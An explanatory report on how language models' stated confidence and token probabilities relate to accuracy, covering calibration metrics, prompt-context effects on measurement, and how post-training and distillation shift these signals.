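# How post-training and distillation change a language model's stated confidence and its token probabilities

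## Two ways a language model shows confidence, and how it is trained

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. People use these models to answer questions, write code and operate other software, often without checking the output, so it matters whether they can tell which answers are likely to be correct. A model provides two kinds of evidence about this. The first is the probabilities it computed for the tokens in its answer. The second is what it writes about its own certainty, such as "80%" when a user asks how sure it is.

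Either kind of confidence is useful only if it tracks accuracy. This agreement is called calibration. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Meteorologists worked on the same problem for weather forecasts long before language models existed, and one of their measures, the Brier score of 1950, is still used.

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training covers everything after that: fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning, and distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher". Post-training turns the base model into a chat assistant or a reasoning model, and it can shift the model's token probabilities and stated confidence by different amounts or in opposite directions.

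### One question, four signals

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, show how a model's probability spreads over different wordings. In their made-up example, a model asked "What is the capital of France?" gives a probability of 0.5 to the string "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Such a case can produce at least four different confidence scores.

Token confidence is a score read from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, the probability of the whole string is a product:

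$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

The factors are the probabilities of the successive tokens, given the question and the tokens already written. In later formulas, $y_{<t}$ means all tokens before position $t$. Each further token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so long answers tend to score low regardless of their quality. A common remedy is the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which Kim and Kang (2026) use as their token score in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. However, the geometric mean can give a less likely answer a higher score. Suppose "Paris" is one token and "It's Paris" is three. The geometric mean is then 0.5 for the short answer and about 0.74 for the long one, although the model is more likely to write the short one. Kuhn and colleagues remark that using the geometric mean has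 little theoretical justification so far. Multiple-choice questions avoid the length problem, since the answer is a single letter and its probability is the score. In both formats, the score also depends on the wording of the prompt.

Semantic confidence is the probability a model gives to an answer's meaning, regardless of wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, so their probabilities add up to 0.9. A longer answer has too many possible phrasings to list, so researchers estimate its semantic confidence by sampling. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw many responses to the same question, use a second language model to reduce each one to a short standard answer, and take the share of the most common answer. They sample at temperature 1, which leaves the distribution as the network computed it; a higher temperature flattens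 it and a lower one sharpens it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, instead group the samples by entailment, putting two answers together if each implies the other. Counting samples works even for commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden. However, a model that learned a common misconception will repeat it across samples, and the agreement will look like confidence in a correct answer.

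P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". For example, if the proposed answer is "Paris" and the model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.97, P(True) is 0.97. This is also a token probability, but it measures the model's verdict on the answer rather than the answer's wording, so it isn't split among paraphrases of the answer. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) uses a similar measure called "indirect logit". A logit is the raw score that the network converts into a probability.

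Verbal confidence, which Lin and colleagues called "verbalized probability", is the certainty that the model writes out. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried several ways of eliciting it. Some of their prompts ask for an answer and a probability together, others ask for the probability in a second exchange, and others offer a list of phrases from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", which the researchers convert to numbers using a survey of 123 people. According to *CALIBER* (2026), a number stated before the reasoning can be based only on the question, while one stated afterward can also be based on the reasoning and the answer. Models also show doubt less explicitly by hedging or refusing to answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, treat these behavioral signals as a separate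 category.

The names used in the literature do not always match these four signals. For example, Tian and colleagues compute their "label probability" from ten samples per question, merging answers that mean the same. This report calls that semantic confidence, though the name suggests token confidence.

### A stated percentage is generated text

Suppose a model answers "Paris" and adds "Probability: 0.80". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) writes such a response as $(r, a, c)$, where $r$ is the reasoning, $a$ the answer and $c$ the stated confidence. The model generates them in that order. Given a prompt $x$, the answer comes from $p(a \mid x, r)$ and the stated confidence from $p(c \mid x, r, a)$, which are distributions over different strings. After "Probability:", the model might assign 0.6 to "0.80",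 0.3 to "0.90" and 0.1 to "1.00". The sampler picks one of these strings, and a second run could produce a different one. None of the three stated values has to equal the probability the model assigns to "Paris". A model could also state a confidence of 0.50 while assigning a token probability of 0.99 to the string "0.50".

The standard architecture does not copy an answer's probability into the text that follows. Once the sampler has picked "Paris", the next step receives the word as input but not its probability. Later steps also have access to the network's internal activations at earlier positions, which may carry information about how reliable the answer is. Stated confidence can therefore reflect token probabilities, but only if training creates that link.

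*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) takes the skeptical view that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they express it. This fairly describes what imitating text alone would produce, but it applies less well to training that compares the number the model states with the outcome.

### Three questions about two signals

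Researchers can ask whether a model's token confidence matches its accuracy, whether its verbal confidence matches its accuracy, and whether the two kinds of confidence match each other. Studies often answer one of these questions and readers take the result as an answer to another, but the answers can differ.

Two confidence signals can both be perfectly calibrated and still disagree. If seven of ten answers are right, a signal that is 0.7 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 1 for the seven right answers and 0 for the three wrong ones. The two signals differ by 0.3 on each right answer and 0.7 on each wrong one, or 0.42 on average. Signals can also agree without being calibrated. If both are 0.95 for all ten answers, they match exactly but are far too high.

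Researchers have measured how closely verbal confidence matches token confidence in several ways. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) subtracts token confidence from verbal confidence for each answer and averages the absolute differences. It builds on *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024), which introduced the term "confidence-probability alignment" for the correlation between stated certainty and answer-token probability. Correlation doesn't capture a constant gap between the two, so a model whose verbal confidence is always 0.2 below its token confidence has a perfect correlation and an average absolute difference of 0.2.

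*MetaFaith* (2025) extends the comparison to ordinary prose, where the model gives no number. It splits a response into assertions $A_1, \ldots, A_N$ and computes

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is how decisive the wording sounds and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the model's intrinsic confidence in the assertion. The name for this property is faithful calibration. None of these measures uses a correctness label, so a model can score perfectly on any of them while getting every question wrong.

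Kim and Kang say that in a comparison, the token score, the stated number and the correctness label must all refer to the same answer to the same question. A study breaks this rule if it compares the token probability of the dataset's reference answer with the certainty the model stated about its own answer.

### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

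$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, since any single answer is either right or wrong. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its overall level. A user needs calibration to read "80%" as a probability, but needs discrimination to pick out the least confident tenth of answers for human review, which can be done with scores on any scale.

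Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there, and weights the differences by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

The overconfidence gap keeps the sign and drops the bins. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

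$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

A positive gap means overconfidence. The gap can be zero in a badly calibrated model if too much confidence on hard questions offsets too little on easy ones. ECE is still above zero in that case if the two groups fall into different bins, and it is never smaller than the size of the gap.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

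$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting an honest probability gives the best expected score. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model reports $c$, the expected penalty is $(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest at $c = q$. This property also makes the Brier score a candidate reward in training.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Writing $c^{+}$ for the confidence in a random right answer and $c^{-}$ for that in a random wrong one,

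$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a model that inflates them all by the same amount keeps the same AUROC.

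In this example, seven of the ten answers are again right, and every answer has a token confidence of 0.95 and a stated confidence of 0.80. The table also includes two comparison cases.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Overconfidence gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, 0.95 on all | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.5 |
| Stated confidence, 0.80 on all | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
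| Constant 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 on the right answers, 0.60 on the wrong | 0.25 | +0.11 | 0.115 | 1 |

All ten answers have a token confidence of 0.95, so they fall in one bin, where accuracy is 0.70 and the calibration error is 0.25. Stated confidence is 0.80 on every answer, 0.15 below token confidence, so its error is only 0.10. Stated confidence is better calibrated in this case, but neither signal distinguishes the three wrong answers from the seven correct ones.

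Always stating 0.70 would bring the ECE down to zero without indicating which answers are right. This is why *CALIBER* and many other papers report AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE. Confidence can also be informative when the ECE is poor. In the last row of the table, the ECE is as bad as that of the constant 0.95, but the confidence values separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and anyone with a sample of graded answers could rescale them.

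The Brier score reflects both properties. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The calibration term is a squared error. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and it is subtracted because a lower Brier score is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy $\bar{y}$ and equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, or 0.21 with seven right out of ten. For the constant 0.95, the sum is $0.25^2 - 0 + 0.21 = 0.2725$. For the last row, it is $0.115 - 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.115$. A model that answers more questions correctly can therefore improve its Brier score without any change in calibration or resolution, which complicates comparisons of models before and after training.

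Published ECE and AUC values are not always comparable. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin, and Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared differences. The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of questions the model answers, not AUROC. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that ECE estimates are statistically biased and depend on binning choices that researchers rarely justify.

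### The stages of training

Pretraining adjusts the network so that it predicts text well. For every token in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that the expected loss is lowest only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. If 70% of texts with a certain beginning continue with one word and 30% with another, the best prediction gives those words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The model is therefore trained to match how often people write something, which is not the same as how often it is true.

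Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually keeps this loss but changes the training text. The model learns to imitate responses to prompts, written by people or other models, and normally only the response tokens count toward the loss. Developers use SFT to teach a model to follow the format of a conversation, obey instructions ("instruction tuning") or reason step by step in a particular style. If the example responses state a confidence, its digits count toward the loss like any other response tokens.

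Learning from human preferences starts from comparisons. People look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those choices, and the language model then trains to earn a high reward $r$, usually with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right)$$

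In this formula, $\pi$ is the language model being trained, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. According to Tian and colleagues, this objective differs from pretraining because it favors putting probability on the preferred answers over matching the relative frequency of possible answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a reward model, and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

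Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with an automatic checker, which compares a final answer with the known solution or runs a program against tests. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Wang and colleagues describe in detail. For each question, the model generates a group of responses. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With six right answers out of eight, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right response gets about +0.58 and a wrong one about −1.73. The update then makes the tokens of the right responses more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards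 produce no update. The basic reward does not depend on how probable the answer was or how certain the model said it was, though some variants add a term for stated certainty.

Distillation on teacher-written text is the simplest way to pass abilities from one model to another. The teacher writes responses, the developer often discards the wrong ones, and supervised fine-tuning trains the student on the rest. The student's training data contains the teacher's words but not its token probabilities. Suppose a teacher would answer "Paris" seven times in ten and "Lyon" three times in ten. A single sample shows only one of these answers, and a filter for correctness removes every "Lyon". A developer who has the teacher's token probabilities can instead train the student to match them, in this case 0.7 and 0.3.

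On-policy distillation has the student write the text. The teacher reads the student's response and computes, at each position, the probabilities it would have given to the next token. Training then reduces the difference between the two distributions, often in this form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

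where $\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. "On-policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for data that come from the model currently in training. The student gets corrections on its own kind of text, mistakes included, and it gets one at every token, where RLVR supplies a single reward for the whole answer.

Self-distillation with privileged context uses the same model as teacher and student, so no larger model is needed. The teacher's prompt adds extra material $s$ to the question, such as a worked solution or feedback on a failed attempt, while the student sees only the question. Training moves the student's distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$ toward the teacher's $\pi(\cdot \mid x, s, y_{<t})$. The extra material is called privileged because the student will not have it when deployed. In the example of the French capital, the teacher would give "Paris" a probability of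 0.99 with that word already in its prompt, and the student would have to learn to give the same probability from the question alone.

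## Measuring the two side by side: benchmarks and scoring choices

To measure how these training stages affect confidence, researchers give a model questions with known answers and record its answer, its stated confidence and the probability it assigned to the answer's tokens. The choice of questions limits what the results can show. The scoring rules can shift a comparison between stated and token confidence by about as much as the difference researchers are trying to measure.

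### Question sets and what they can show

The questions in TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA have short factual answers and test recall, with little need for reasoning. TriviaQA pairs each trivia question with a list of accepted spellings of the answer. SciQ covers school science. TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects where many people hold false beliefs, so a model that learned a misconception from its training text can be confidently wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, warn that questions about well-known facts or common misconceptions may hide how often models get obscure facts wrong. They prefer questions about rare entities, such as which American station first showed a particular Canadian reality series.

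Free-text answers need a rule for what counts as correct. Kim and Kang ignore case and punctuation, and accept an answer if it matches a reference answer, contains one, or is contained in one. When they required an exact match, average accuracy on TriviaQA, SciQ and MMLU fell from 0.493 to 0.387. On TruthfulQA, whose reference answers are often whole sentences, exact-match accuracy was below 0.05 for every model. ECE compares confidence with accuracy, so a stricter rule raises an overconfident model's ECE even when its confidence stays the same.

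MMLU, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are multiple-choice sets. MMLU has four options per question and covers subjects from philosophy to physics. MMLU-Pro is harder and has up to ten options, and SuperGPQA asks graduate-level questions, also with about ten. Token confidence is easy to read here because the answer is a single letter. Researchers usually rescale the letters' probabilities so that they add up to one:

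$$c = \frac{p(\text{chosen letter})}{\sum_k p(\text{letter } k)}$$

If a model gives "B" a probability of 0.6, the other three answer letters 0.2 in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.2, its confidence in "B" is 0.75 after rescaling over the four letters. The rescaled confidence in the most probable letter is always at least 0.25 with four options and at least 0.1 with ten, so confidence scores from question sets with different numbers of options are not directly comparable.

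The options also give the model information it can use when stating its confidence. If three of four options are absurd, the model can choose the fourth by elimination and state high confidence, which then reflects the list as well as the model's knowledge. *Confidence Under the Hood* repeats the options in the prompt that asks for confidence so that the model can compare its choice with the others. In ordinary use, people rarely give a model a short list that includes the right answer.

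Competition mathematics avoids both problems. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so grading is simple and guessing rarely works. But the exam has only 30 questions a year. If a model gets 70% of them right, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about 16 percentage points. If its confidence values are spread evenly over ten bins, with three answers in each, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.19, because accuracy in such small bins is mostly noise. If a model gets 27 questions right, its AUROC depends on where the three wrong answers rank by confidence. Sampling each question many times gives a better estimate for those 30 questions but adds no new ones. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) instead pools 933 problems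 from exams going back to 1983, but the models may have seen many of them in training.

### The same answer in three contexts

Early comparisons disagreed about which signal to trust. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than the frequencies of sampled answers. Ni et al. (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found that token probabilities were the better guide on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The two studies used different models, questions and probability scores, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

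Kim and Kang kept the answers fixed and changed only the measurement. They tested five open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects, leaving out the options in SciQ and MMLU. This gives 20 combinations of model and dataset, each with 734 to 1,155 answers. The prompt, taken from Tian and colleagues, asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, and the model replied with a line starting "Guess:" and another starting "Probability:". From then on, the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label stayed the same. Kim and Kang then computed the token confidence of that answer, as a geometric mean, after three different pieces of text:

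- In the bare context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the answer opens the model's reply.
- In the "Answer:" slot, the user's message is the question alone, and the reply starts with "Answer:".
- In the "Guess:" slot, the user's message is the full confidence prompt, and the reply starts with "Guess:". This is where the model originally wrote the answer.

| Confidence score, average of 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
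|---|---|---|
| Token, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, "Answer:" slot | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token, "Guess:" slot | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |

On average, stated confidence ranks the answers better than token confidence in the bare context and worse in the "Guess:" slot. Switching between these contexts changed the AUROC gap between the two signals by 0.189 on average, more than the average size of the gap in the bare context (0.145). The ECE gap changed by 0.287, compared with a bare-context gap of 0.304. Under each metric, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes supported by the 95% confidence intervals.

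The average ECE of token confidence is nearly the same in both contexts because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. The mean token score rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the "Guess:" slot. The score was below accuracy in 18 combinations in the bare context and above accuracy in all 20 in the "Guess:" slot. A higher score helps calibration only when the model is usually right. Token confidence was better calibrated in the "Guess:" slot in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 0.5, and in none with accuracy below 0.5. Token AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, so the context also changed how token confidence ranked the answers.

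Kim and Kang then changed the prompt one piece at a time to see what caused this. The AUROC gap, which is positive when stated confidence is better, was +0.134 in the bare context and +0.153 after they moved "Answer:" into the model's reply. It fell to −0.019 when they added an instruction to give only a short guess, and to −0.055 with the full confidence prompt. Asking for a probability barely affected ranking. With the "Guess:" marker in place, token AUROC was 0.759 without the request and 0.757 with it, although the request raised the mean token score from 0.663 to 0.732.

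The likely reason is that a chat model usually answers a bare question in a sentence, so "The" is a much more probable first word than "Paris" even if the model is certain of the answer. Instructing the model to give only its guess makes most other phrasings much less probable.

Token confidence is also higher for answers that came from the prompt used to score them. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers using only the short-guess instruction. In the bare context, the original and new answers had nearly the same mean score, 0.149 and 0.157. In the "Guess:" slot, where the model had written the original answers, the original answers scored 0.732 and the new ones 0.545.

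The effect of context was at least as large in four bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters. It was smaller on multiple-choice questions, where even the plain prompt includes an instruction to answer with a letter. The ECE gap on those questions changed by 0.071 on average, and by 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B, the only model with a large change. The effect was also weaker in base versions of the five models, where the gap changed by 0.140 in ECE and 0.137 in AUROC, and token AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. The base-model result is much less certain than the main one, because the base models often didn't follow the requested format and three of the five gave usable replies to fewer than 40% of the questions.

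Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral and that researchers should measure token confidence under the prompt in which they will use the score. For a system that decides whether to show its own answer, that is the prompt that produced the answer. Of the 15 scoring methods they reviewed from 12 earlier studies, nine measured token confidence under a prompt that did not ask for confidence and six under a prompt that did. For four of the 15, the papers did not state the context explicitly. These differences may explain some of the disagreement in this literature, although Kim and Kang's experiment covered only short English answers that open models wrote without reasoning.

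### Stated confidence in supplied answers

Stated confidence also depends on details of the measurement. In a further test, Kim and Kang wrote an answer after "Guess:" themselves and had the models fill in only the probability. The models gave the dataset's correct answer just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. They gave both answers equal confidence in 46% of pairs and the wrong answer more in 22%. The models could state low confidence, since they gave answers taken from unrelated questions 0.183 on average.

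On TriviaQA, the wording of a correct answer affected the models' confidence more than its correctness did. The models gave the dataset's main form of the answer 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative on its list of accepted answers. When Kim and Kang used that alternative as the correct answer, the models gave the plausible wrong answer 0.019 more confidence than the correct one. The main form matched the model's own correct answer 77% of the time, while the alternative matched it only 18% of the time, so the models may have been responding partly to how familiar the wording was. They also gave their own wrong answers slightly more confidence than another model's wrong answers. Researchers who ask a model to rate supplied answers therefore need to report where the answers came from and their exact wording.

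### Which tokens to count

A model that reasons in writing may produce hundreds of tokens before its final answer, so researchers have to decide which of them count toward token confidence. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) compared these choices in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. They tested five models, including ordinary chat models, a reasoning model and a distilled model, on three sets of arithmetic word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and GSMHard, which uses larger numbers. An abstract of the work for the ICML 2026 conference is titled *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*.

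They computed the arithmetic and geometric means of the token probabilities, once over the whole response and once over the final answer only. They also tested P(True) and a method called Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of the network. Ma and colleagues kept the written response fixed, ran the model over it $T$ times with different parts switched off, and compared the resulting distributions $p_1, \ldots, p_T$ for each answer token:

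$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and $\bar p$ is the average of the $T$ distributions. If half the runs put all their probability on "12" and the other half put it all on "15", each distribution has zero entropy but their average has positive entropy, so disagreement is high. A fixed formula turns high disagreement into low confidence.

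| ECE of each score | Accuracy | Mean over whole response | Mean over final answer | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

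The probability of the final answer alone is nearly useless as a confidence score for the reasoning model. Its ECE matches the error rate, at 0.042 when 4.2% of the answers are wrong and 0.190 when 19% are wrong, as it would if every answer had a confidence of 1. By the time the model writes its final answer, it has usually reached that number in its reasoning, so it repeats the number with a probability near 1 whether or not it is right. The ECE of 0.042 is low mainly because GSM8K is easy for this model.

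The arithmetic mean of token probabilities over the whole response had a lower ECE than either final-answer score in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The mean does carry some information about correctness. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the running average tended to rise during right responses and fall during wrong ones. But there is no particular reason for the mean to equal the chance that the final number is right. For the same model, the mean's ECE rose from 0.053 on GSM8K to 0.457 on GSMHard, where accuracy was less than half as high and the mean did not drop with it. At least part of the low ECE on GSM8K came from the mean happening to be close to the model's accuracy on that dataset.

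Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, but the comparison favors it. Ma and colleagues chose a separate dropout rate for each combination of model and dataset, while the simple averages had no settings to tune. Dropout also needs about five extra runs.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarizes an answer's log-probabilities in six ways, including their mean, their minimum and the value for the first token. "Token probability" can also refer to the tokens of the stated confidence number instead of those of the answer. In one test, Wang and colleagues let the model write "0." and then read the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next. If "8" has a probability of 0.6 and "9" has 0.4, they weight the midpoints of the ranges 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0 by these probabilities and get $0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.89$. This measures verbal confidence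 more finely, but it doesn't directly measure how probable the answer was.

### Do stated and token confidence agree?

Other studies compare the two signals directly, without considering whether the answers are correct. *Confidence Under the Hood*, from 2024, used multiple-choice questions. After the model answered, a second prompt showed it the question, the options and its answer, which was attributed to another model, and asked for a certainty rating on a six-step scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". The Spearman rank correlation between these ratings and the probabilities of the chosen letters averaged 0.42 for GPT-4. For the original GPT-3 and two small open models, it was close to zero or inconsistent in sign. Even for GPT-4, the two signals could differ widely on a single question. When asked where someone met a friend they had known since kindergarten, it chose "School"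 with a probability of 0.99 but then gave a rating that converts to 0.20.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, extended this work to 30 open models and ten tasks. On the eight classification tasks, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability across individual questions averaged only 0.135. When they averaged each signal over all questions in a setting and compared settings, the correlation was 0.483. A model that sounds more confident overall tends to have higher token probabilities overall, but its stated confidence only weakly predicts which of its answers have higher probabilities. The question-level correlation is the relevant one for systems that filter or flag individual answers.

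In Zhang and colleagues' study, whether chat or base models showed closer agreement depended on the measure. Chat models had a slightly higher average correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities (0.172 against 0.118, just short of statistical significance), but their stated confidence was further in value from their token probabilities and worse calibrated. The spread of stated confidence explains part of this. A model that always gives 9 out of 10 can't have any correlation with its token probabilities, while one that uses more of the scale can rank answers better and still give values far from those probabilities. In a regression, a wider spread was associated with both higher correlation and greater distance. Zhang and colleagues also found that criticism, praise or irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probabilities.

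Agreement is also weak in machine translation, where *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) reports little to no correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities for two models. *Oops, Wait* (2026) is an exception, reporting strong positive correlations in reasoning models. However, it uses an unusual token score, which adds up the probabilities of words associated with correct reasoning and subtracts those of words associated with incorrect reasoning. This score may well contain more information about correctness than the probability of the answer.

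In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For calibrated token probabilities, the ability to predict the decision was closely tied to the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence may reflect a readiness to stand by an answer, which would explain why it can differ from token confidence without being random.

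Models more often express doubt in ordinary prose than in numbers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, created the faithfulness score that *MetaFaith* later applied more widely. It compares how decisive an answer sounds, as rated by a judge model, with the model's confidence, measured as the share of 20 further samples that do not contradict the answer. If a model always sounds certain, its average score equals its mean confidence, so a model that rarely contradicts itself can score well without ever hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore averaged the score within ten confidence bins and gave each bin equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 on this measure. Without special instructions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they almost never hedged.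 The best score with a prompt that asked for hedging was 0.70.

These scores depend heavily on the judge. Yona and colleagues found that their judge's ratings generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret phrases such as "highly likely". In a larger check, *MetaFaith* reports a correlation with human ratings of only 0.210 for that scoring method, compared with 0.665 for its own. However, *MetaFaith* uses agreement between samples as its confidence measure because other measures had matched the models' wording poorly in early tests, and choosing a measure for this reason makes the models look more faithful.

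Gani and colleagues compared the decisiveness of the same long reasoning texts with three estimates of internal confidence, and the correlation varied widely with the estimate. Across whole texts, decisiveness had a Spearman correlation of 0.631 with an estimate based on next-token probabilities but only 0.104 with agreement between resampled steps. Across individual steps, the correlations were 0.445 for the token-based estimate, 0.163 for resampling agreement, and 0.210 for a third estimate that also used the network's internal activations. Any claim about whether a reasoning model's wording matches its confidence therefore has to specify the estimate. Faithfulness also depended little on accuracy in their results. One distilled DeepSeek model got 63% of the AIME problems right and 6% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Its faithfulness under the token-based estimate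 was 0.788 on AIME and 0.785 on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Comparing a model before and after training

A study of training has to separate changes in the model from changes in the measurement. Kim and Kang's results indicate roughly how large the measurement changes can be. The table shows how far the gap between stated and token confidence moved, on average, when they changed one measurement choice. Where the table gives a range, it covers the bare context and the "Guess:" slot and, in the last row, several estimators as well.

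| Choice | Change in ECE gap | Change in AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Context in which token confidence is read | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own | 0.054–0.224 | 0.061–0.093 |
| Exact match instead of the looser grading rule | 0.005–0.181 | 0.027–0.033 |
| First token only instead of all answer tokens | 0.054–0.060 | 0.026–0.070 |
| A different estimator of calibration error | 0.004–0.027 | does not apply |

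Both scores and the label should refer to the same answer, but in the second row they don't, which can make token confidence look better than it is. In the "Guess:" slot, the reference answer had an average token score of 0.460 when the model's answer was right and 0.105 when it was wrong, a wider gap than for the model's own answers. Nobody could use this score in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer.

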